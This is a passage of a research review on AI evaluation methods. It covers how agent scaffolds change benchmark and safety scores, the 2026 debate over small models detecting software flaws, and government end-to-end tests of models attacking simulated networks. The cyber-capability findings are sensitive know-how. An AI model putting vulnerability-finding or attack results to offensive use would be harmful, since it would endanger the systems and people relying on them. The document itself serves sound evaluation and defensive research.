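The first scaffold was ReAct. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, has one role that plans, one that acts, and one that accepts the answer or sends it back for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

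The table shows scores, in percent, on the 86 harder questions. The scores exclude attempts that ended early because of an error in the connection to Anthropic's models. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst scaffolds in percentage points, first excluding those attempts and then counting them as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap, errors counted as wrong |
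|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's three models fit that prediction on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap.

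The scaffolds offered different tools, so their structure alone doesn't account for the 28-point gap for Opus. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a separate search tool and a text editor instead. Opus may have gained from the search tool rather than from planning or review. The fair comparison is between the two scaffolds with identical tools, where Opus's scores differ by only one point. The difference is 11 points for Gemini and 26 for Haiku, so a scaffold's structure can matter a great deal, though Opus's result isn't evidence of this.

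The connection error, which ended 314 attempts, adds more uncertainty. All of these attempts were by Anthropic's models with the two more elaborate scaffolds. Opus lost 43 of its 258 attempts at the harder questions with Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting all 43 as failures makes the gap to ReAct 14 points, and counting them all as successes makes it 31. The figure of 28 is accurate only if the lost attempts were about as easy as the others. They may have been harder, since the error occurred when a run had grown so long that the software had removed earlier material.

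Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the pre-registered plan was to leave it on. A model that can't think at length before acting may gain more from a separate planning step, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found weak evidence of this on 45 difficult software tasks. Switching reasoning off lowered one small model's score by 11 points with a minimal scaffold but raised it by two to three points with two more elaborate scaffolds. Eleven points is only five tasks, so chance could explain much of that difference.

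The small gap for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence for a different reason, even though Starace reports that its confidence interval narrowly excludes zero. The gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and three equally good scaffolds will almost always produce some gap by chance. The evidence for Opus is better, because directly comparing Planner-Actor-Rater with ReAct gives an interval of 6 to 22 points even with the errors counted as wrong.

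### Smaller differences on programming tasks

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were holding models back. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex. Claude Code and Codex are coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. To see how much chance could matter, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data (the bootstrap). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

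METR looked for faults that might have lowered the products' scores. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, so METR scored those runs again. It also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code, which barely changed the preliminary result. One remaining explanation is that companies design these products for a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering the user more help, although no user was present.

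Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The success rates were 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. Token use differed far more between scaffolds. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, a 40-fold difference that also appeared with MiniMax.

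Part of that difference may come from how the two programs count tokens. Goose took 18 steps per attempt with Qwen and needed about two attempts for each solved task, so 28,000 tokens per solved task is roughly 750 per step. That is very little for a scaffold that normally sends the whole record of the run to the model at every step. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes.

Liu and Han added a control that most such studies lack. They reran the same model with the same scaffold to measure how much scores vary by chance. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a command line. On the 45 difficult tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, the same share as repeating the run. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

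On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. One model's results show why a single run is not enough. The three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but two of them differed by 3.4 points in the second, which would have counted as statistically significant on its own.

They also found exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two scaffolds, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When Claude Code hit its limit, it asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the difficult tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the larger set. The most expensive scaffold cost three to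 four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with another.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a similar test on 642 software tasks. Scores with the best and worst of three scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for a third. The first two models solved about 96% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model.

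Percentages of variance explained make effects look smaller than they are. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with one scaffold and 60% with another, and evaluators use both equally often. Half of all attempts then succeed, so the variance of the outcomes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance of the two averages is 0.1² = 0.01. The scaffold therefore explains only 4% of the variance, although it changes the score by 20 percentage points.

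Averages over many models can also hide a scaffold's effects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that scores vary 5.2 times as much between models as between scaffolds. That calculation gives each scaffold one fixed effect for all models, so a scaffold that helps one model and harms another can appear to make no difference.

### Earlier estimates and what replaced them

The older estimates mostly compared a scaffold with almost nothing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other improvements made after a model's main training. It compared them by *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more computing power the main training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For example, if a tool raises a model's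 score from 40% to 55%, and the main training would have needed eight times as much computing power to reach 55% without the tool, the gain is eight. Most of the improvements reviewed had a gain of more than five, and some more than 20.

These factors can't be applied to a current model because they describe the models of 2023, many of which had little training in using tools. They also depend on how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with training. If extra training hardly helps, even a small improvement from a tool equals an enormous amount of extra computing power.

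METR measured the effect of such training in 2024. With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5% of a set of moderately easy tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. This difference may be somewhat too large, because METR had spent only a day or two looking for prompts that suited the raw model. METR then gave the June 2023 version better tools and had it propose eight actions at every step, with a second model choosing among them. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds that other developers had built did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

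AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks how much the best scaffold from outside developers improves on a minimal ReAct scaffold on a software benchmark. The best scaffold helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but its advantage then shrank. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

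Researchers have since moved to comparisons like those of Starace and of Liu and Han, which test the same current models with several working scaffolds. These comparisons are better evidence about evaluations today, because evaluators usually have a scaffold already and need to know whether another would beat it. They can't give a single number to replace the old factors, because a scaffold's effect varies by model.

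### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how basic the starting scaffold is. Adding a command line or a way to shorten the record can keep a model from getting stuck. When two scaffolds both have those features, switching between them should matter less, which fits the small differences that METR and Liu and Han found.

But large gaps can also appear between complete scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 39 tasks in which a model must run the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. The table gives success rates in percent. The developer's own product is Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models. CORE-Agent is an open-source scaffold.

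| Model | Developer's own product | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |

Reasoning settings varied between cells, but GPT-5.4 used the same one with Codex and CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent can't simply be a bad scaffold, since Opus 4.6 solved every task with it. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out why GPT-5.4 had done badly with CORE-Agent. It had read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% with Codex. Across all the models, reading answers off charts worked 93% of the time if the code had run properly first, but only about half the time if the model had given up on the original code, which happened much more often with CORE-Agent than with Codex.

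Training for a particular scaffold may cause similar mismatches. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. METR found that a developer's own product isn't always the best choice, although it did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had adapted for Codex.

Stronger models aren't reliably less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When a score of at least 0.8 counted as success, stronger models' results tended to vary less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). That pattern disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16).

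The effect of tools and scaffolds also depends on the task. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the ready-made file tools raised a Mistral model's success rate by 23 points on software problems but lowered it by seven on command-line tasks. The software problems required the model to find and edit the right file in a large project, and a third of its runs without the tools ended before it had edited anything. The benefit of Claude Code for Opus 4.5 also varied between tests. METR saw no gain over ReAct, but *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.4% with Claude Code and 45.9% with a standard scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. These were separate test setups, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

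Chance explains many of the small gaps. If two scaffolds are equally good and their outcomes differ on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(*d*/*n*).

The standard error is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445 if *d* = 0.13, the rate Liu and Han measured on their difficult tasks. About 95% of random differences are smaller than two standard errors, so a gap of up to 11 points on 45 tasks could easily be due to chance. The largest difference Vats and Golev found, eight points on 50 tasks, is within that range, but GPT-5.4's gap of 44 points on 39 tasks is far outside it.

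### How scaffolds change safety scores

Scaffolds can also change measurements of how a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

On average, ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating copies of the model each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance that differences within two points were too small to matter. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It usually dropped the answer choices from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering a different kind of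 question than the benchmark's.

Gringras then asked the same questions with and without answer choices, which changed most scores by about five to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the change doesn't show that the models had become more or less safe.

The averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a developer who tests a model directly and then releases it inside a scaffold can't assume that the safety score still applies, even if the scaffold makes little difference on average.

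### What a score from one scaffold supports

A poor score with one scaffold doesn't show how well the model would do in another setup, and no standard correction accounts for the difference. Adding five points would have been enough for most of the pairs Liu and Han tested on their larger set, but far too little for GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent.

Comparisons between models also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 49 points lower than Opus 4.6 when both used CORE-Agent, but when each used its developer's own product, GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 36. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimates run from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a version of the benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues used. Even where agreement is high, a capable model can rank near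 the bottom when paired with a scaffold that suits it poorly.

Keeping the scaffold and token budget constant is still useful for tracking progress over time, as AISI does for its cybersecurity time horizons. But if newer models gain more from better scaffolds than older ones did, the best systems users can build will improve faster than the measured trend.

Evaluators who need to know the most a model can do should try scaffolds that work in different ways. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then measures performance on a separate, larger set. This avoids the common mistake of choosing a scaffold and reporting its score on the same tasks. If evaluators tried five equally good scaffolds that way, the best score would be partly due to luck.

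Comparing scaffolds reliably takes many tasks. At the rate of random disagreement that Liu and Han found, an evaluation needs about 100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points, and about 400 for a difference of five points. Dangerous-capability evaluations often have far fewer, especially of the longest and most informative tasks. AISI's set, for example, has six cybersecurity tasks of eight hours or more. Repeating each task helps average out luck within that task, but it can't show whether the result would hold on other tasks.

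With so few tasks, reading the records of failed runs may reveal more than comparing scores. A response cut off by a length limit or a call to a tool that doesn't exist is a spurious failure in METR's sense, and another scaffold could fix it. Faulty reasoning that recurs with several scaffolds is better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

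## When the test does part of the work: small models and software flaws

A test can also make a component look better than it is by doing part of the task for it. This became the main issue in a dispute about software security in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic first gave access only to a group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. That head start is much less useful if cheap public models can already find the same flaws. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, almost immediately published a test suggesting that they could.

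### Eight models and one isolated function

To attack a program through an unknown flaw, someone has to work out where to look in what may be millions of lines of code, detect the flaw there, confirm that it is real, and then use it. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, divides the work in much the same way in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), and adds a stage for writing a repair.

Fort extracted the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had featured in its announcement. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. He gave each of eight models a single function (a block of code that does one job) from that code and notes on where its input comes from. Each model answered one request, without tools. All eight reported the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

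A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One model explained it fully, and Fort gave a second model partial credit. Another model had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but declared the OpenBSD code safe. Fort concluded that ability in this field doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, and that a security company's advantage comes from the system it builds around the model.

This experiment tested only detection. Fort had already done the first stage by choosing the function, and he often added hints about what to consider. He also asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but no model wrote or ran an attack. Fort listed these limits and called the scores an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The hints could have raised the scores, but the models also lacked tools that might have helped them, so the scores aren't strictly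 an upper bound.

### The same models on repaired code

All the code in the FreeBSD test was flawed, so a model that always answered "flawed" would have got full marks. A reader noticed that one model still reported a flaw after the function had been repaired. On 9 April, Fort published results for six models that he had run three times on each version. The models were right in all 18 runs on the original function, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one, they reported a flaw that was no longer there.

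Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run on both the flawed and the repaired function, so their verdicts gave no information about whether the flaw was present. The repaired function serves the same purpose as a prior-only control in brain-to-text research, because it shows what a model reports when the flaw is absent.

Across all six models, a report of a flaw was 1.5 times as likely for the flawed function as for the repaired one (100% against 67%). If someone initially thought a function was equally likely to be flawed or repaired, a report would raise their probability of a flaw only from 50% to 60%.

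These models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on the repaired function, which looks almost the same as the flawed one. Fort also suspects that his prompt encouraged them to report something. But false alarms also occur with other code and larger models. When Fort gave more than 25 models a short, harmless program that looks unsafe, many large models called it dangerous, while some small ones got it right. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports high false-alarm rates for eight leading models reading source code.

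### Ten flaws in 10,000 functions

False alarms do the most damage when real flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten are flawed. A model detects all ten but also reports 60% of the 9,990 sound functions. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) It then makes

9,990 × 0.6 = 5,994

false reports and ten true ones, so about one report in 600 is right. If a person needed half an hour to check each report, the whole pile would take 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Yet this model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of flawed functions.

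The table shows what happens with a better detector, or with a checker that reviews every report from the original one.

| System | True reports | False reports | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 10 | 5,994 | 0.17% |
| Detector with a 6% false-alarm rate | 10 | 599 | 1.6% |
| Original detector, checker passes 1% of false reports | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Original detector, checker passes 0.1% of false reports | 10 | 6 | 63% |
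| The same, but the checker also rejects three true reports | 7 | 6 | 54% |

Even this poor detector becomes useful when paired with an accurate checker. At one dollar per automatic check, checking the whole pile would cost about $6,000. An evaluator could wrongly dismiss the model after seeing only its false-alarm rate, or wrongly conclude from the detection rate alone that it could work without the checker.

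Asking the same model again is a much weaker check, because it may repeat its mistakes. Half of the models in Fort's test made the same mistake in all three runs.

A more reliable check is to run the program and see whether the reported flaw makes it fail. This check can also reject real flaws, because a model may detect a flaw that it can't demonstrate (see the last row of the table).

### From one function to a whole kernel

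Fort answered the objection about isolated code a week after his first post. In *System Over Model* (2026), he describes a simple scanner that handles every file the same way. It prompts a model once to summarize the file, once to look for flaws, and several more times to review each reported flaw and reject the weak ones.

Fort first gave the scanner the complete 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models ran three times each on the flawed file and on a repaired version. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and falsely reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of these models had also taken part in the earlier test. With the isolated function, they had detected the flaw in all nine runs and falsely reported it in four of nine runs on the repaired code. With the scanner, they detected it in six of nine runs and falsely reported it in one of nine. The extra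 review probably explains part of the drop in false reports, though the models also had a longer text to read. Fort counted only false reports of this flaw, so the figures exclude any mistaken reports about other parts of the file.

He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. He used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, without directing it to any particular part of the code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real bugs that FreeBSD's developers had not known about. A maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

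This is much better evidence for AISLE's view than the first experiment, because it includes the search for the right place. The scanner reported hundreds of findings in 35,000 files, so it flagged at most about 3% of the files, far below the 60% in the example. But Fort did not state how many of the 30 to 40 were real, and nobody knows how many flaws the scan missed. He expects the scanner would miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. People and other AI tools did the final confirmation, so the small model should not get all the credit.

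### The critics' test

Semgrep, which also sells tools for scanning code, argued that AISLE had isolated the flawed code before the test began. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the same two flaws. It gave them either the whole file or only the flawed function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability.

On the FreeBSD flaw, four of the models gave at least a partly correct explanation as their main finding in 22 of 32 runs when shown only the function, but in only two of 32 when shown the whole file. (Semgrep's figures for the fifth model, DeepSeek R1, are inconsistent.) On the OpenBSD flaw, the models never gave a complete answer in 40 runs with the whole file, and they made the right function their main finding only once. Isolating the code therefore accounted for much of the models' success, even though these models were far more expensive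 than the ones Fort had used.

However, there are better ways to use these models than a plain request. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a review process that divides the code into chunks. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Opus 4.6 had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's runs with the whole file. If the setup made no difference, all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs by chance only 1 time in 165. Differences in scoring or in how much code the model received could explain some of this, but the result fits AISLE's claim that the surrounding system matters a great deal.

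### What AISLE's record adds

AISLE's system has also found flaws in real software. By July 2026, the company listed 287 officially registered flaws in 78 projects, 134 of them rated high or critical in severity. In a reply to critics, Fort pointed out that AISLE ranked above Anthropic in four of the eight categories of a public tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, including total flaws. Such totals also depend on how much each company spends and publishes, and AISLE acknowledges that both may have unpublished findings.

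AISLE's record is good evidence that finding serious flaws doesn't require Mythos. It is weaker evidence about what small models can do, because the full system has used many models, including Anthropic's, and relies on AISLE's security expertise.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested small models more directly. The researchers disclose that they all worked for AISLE or had ties to it. They ran ten inexpensive models through a fixed scanner on 95 flaws from AISLE's list, four times each. The best model rediscovered 65 flaws and the weakest 38, while all ten together found 85. A single run found about two-thirds of what the same model found in four. With summaries switched on, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of much basic infrastructure.

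These scores still don't cover the first stage, because the scanner was given the one to seven files that contained each flaw. Every case also contained a real flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model flags sound code. A reviewer would have had to read three or four findings for each rediscovered flaw, and even more in a complete program where most files have no serious flaw.

The choice of flaws could make the scores too high or too low. AISLE's own system had already found all 95, so they may be easier than average for a similar scanner to find. But *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that a model scored against such a list gets no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on it.

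Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on both sides. At 21 organisations, records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have caused this rise, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already examined. Even a good detector will have a low share of correct reports when few flaws are left to find.

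Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was clearly ahead of other models at exploiting flaws, and less clearly ahead at finding them. Its advantage in finding them probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. If so, its lead was mainly in the stages that Fort's first experiment left out.

### The AI Security Institute's end-to-end tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview on separate skills and on complete attacks against simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, each of which tests a specific skill. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack described earlier, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in three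 of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The model failed to complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack such equipment. A later checkpoint (a version saved later in training) finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI notes that its estimates can change substantially with an updated version of the same model. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the three successes show that the earlier failure wasn't a lasting limit.

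In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared these closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro also matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but it did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. So the tests of separate skills made both open-weight models look closer to the leaders than the end-to-end tests did.

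Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3. The table combines results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) with AISI's earlier results for The Last Ones.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 |
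| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | – |

The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps in the joint assessment. The gap between them and Kimi K3 was wider on a test that gave models a known flaw and measured how far they could get in exploiting it. Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

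AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because the comparison uses only a few networks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked security skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. For Kimi K3, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation.

The model also skips part of a real attacker's work in these networks, because it starts with access, a route through is sure to exist, and no defenders respond to alarms. The results cannot settle the dispute over AISLE's claims either, since attacking a simulated network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in a large program, and the comparison left out the small models that Fort had used.

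### Whole programs without hints

Newer benchmarks come closer to testing what AISLE and its critics disagreed about. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. The agents usually wrote a repair when they were given an input that triggered the flaw, but they did much worse when they first had to find the flaw and demonstrate it.

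In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a complete project and a written description of the flaw to look for. The best of nine combinations of model and scaffold located 7 of the 31 hardest flaws, and the same model located only 3 with a different scaffold. The agents could read files but not run the program, so they could not check their guesses. The three models tested were also weaker than the best available, so the scores are little evidence of how well the leading models would do.

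The most demanding test gives no hints. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents 12 compiled Windows components without source code. The instructions named the component and asked for every bug that could crash it. For each bug, the agent had to supply a demonstration, which an automatic judge reran on fresh virtual machines. A language model then decided whether the crash matched the explanation and whether the agent had already reported the bug. In a separate trial, the judge rejected all 30 reports that paired a real crash with a wrong explanation. The benchmark therefore covers finding the vulnerable code, detecting the bug and confirming it, but not exploiting it beyond causing a crash.

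Four closed models found between 25 and 116 different bugs each, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19. Across all the experiments, the agents found 146 bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had examined. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, had hardly begun to run out of bugs, finding 43 new ones in its last million output tokens, nearly twice as many as in the million before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found only two in its last million.

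These results still give some support to AISLE's argument about cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less per bug than any other model, and the bugs it found had a higher estimated value than those found by Grok 4.7, a closed model, at a twentieth of the cost. Tools also mattered, since GPT-6 Sol reported 67% fewer bugs without the program that translates compiled code into a more readable form.

Kim and colleagues also recorded which functions each agent inspected, so they could separate finding the right function from recognising a bug in it. They examined 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown bug. In 77 of them, another model had inspected the same function within the same number of tokens but never reported a bug in it. Semgrep was right that isolating the code makes detection much easier, but many of these models reached the right function by themselves and still missed the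 bug.

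## Elicitation practice judged by the standards of decoding research

A score from a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on both the model and the setup around it. Results from speech and brain-signal decoders also depend on several parts, and careful researchers in that field publish enough detail to show what each part contributed. Their practice suggests questions to ask about a *system card*, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

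### Five habits and the questions they suggest

| Habit in decoding research | Question for a dangerous-capability report |
|---|---|
| Report the component's score beside the composed system's | How did the model do on the separate skills, and how did it do on the whole task with tools? |
| Change the prior and keep the component fixed | How does the score change if only the tools, scaffold or prompt changes? |
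| Run the prior alone | What does the rest of the setup score without the part that gets the credit? |
| Tune the combination on separate data | Did the evaluators choose the setup on different tasks from the ones they scored? |
| Widen the search until the score levels off | What happens with more attempts and tokens, and had the score stopped rising? |

Willett and colleagues published phoneme and word error rates side by side and tried a better language model on the same recordings. Some decoding studies are less careful. One EEG-to-text system appeared to work, but Jo and colleagues found that it scored about as well on random numbers as on EEG recordings.

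The right control depends on what is credited with the result. In brain-to-text research, the control removes the brain signal. If a company reports that its model helped biologists plan an experiment, the control is similar biologists working without the model. If it reports that the model detected a flaw in some code, the control is the same code with the flaw fixed, as in Fort's follow-up test.

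Choosing a setup on the same tasks used for the final score inflates that score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good scaffolds on 50 tasks, and each scaffold has an even chance of solving each task. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average, by luck alone. On 50 new tasks, the same scaffold would average about 50%.

OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* gives a harmless example of changing two parts at once. It reports that the new model completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as customers could with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the figure also includes the effect of an improved Codex scaffold. Customers who get both may not care which one helped. The difference matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker could combine a better scaffold with an older model or one that anybody can download.

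Separating the two effects takes four sets of runs. The table gives invented success rates.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

The new model adds 10 points with the old scaffold and 30 with the new one. If a company published only the 40% and the 75%, readers could not tell whether the new scaffold is dangerous with the old model. Even with all four numbers, nobody can divide the 35-point gain neatly between model and scaffold, because 20 of those points appear only when both change.

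### What the written rules ask for

The AI Security Institute's protocol asks its researchers to establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They have to keep test answers out of the tuning material and allow for differences between practice and test tasks. They also report techniques that failed, which saves colleagues from repeating the work and makes a lucky success easier to recognise.

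The protocol treats elicitation partly as a way to imitate particular attackers, who differ so much in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power that one score can't represent them all. An evaluator could report one result for somebody who types plain requests and another for a team that runs several cooperating copies of the model. Decoding researchers seldom need separate results like these, because they usually know who will use the device. The institute wrote the protocol for its own staff and still regards the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms.

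Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve the model's training, prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, then score it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs during the test, they can fix the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. The last option may make the score too high, since the model could have failed later for another reason.

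A fix that helps with one task can hurt with another. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one. METR's guidelines let evaluators correct such failures during the test, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain. Two careful teams could report different scores for the same model, so readers need to know which choice the evaluators made. The guidelines also list warning signs, such as poor results on easy tasks, which suggest faulty elicitation, and occasional success on very hard ones, which may mean that a lucky guess can score well.

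Company thresholds are less specific about testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quotes the two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies a number of attempts or a cost, so the company's staff would have to decide whether one success in 1,000 expensive runs was enough.

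*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%. It would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting measurable thresholds.

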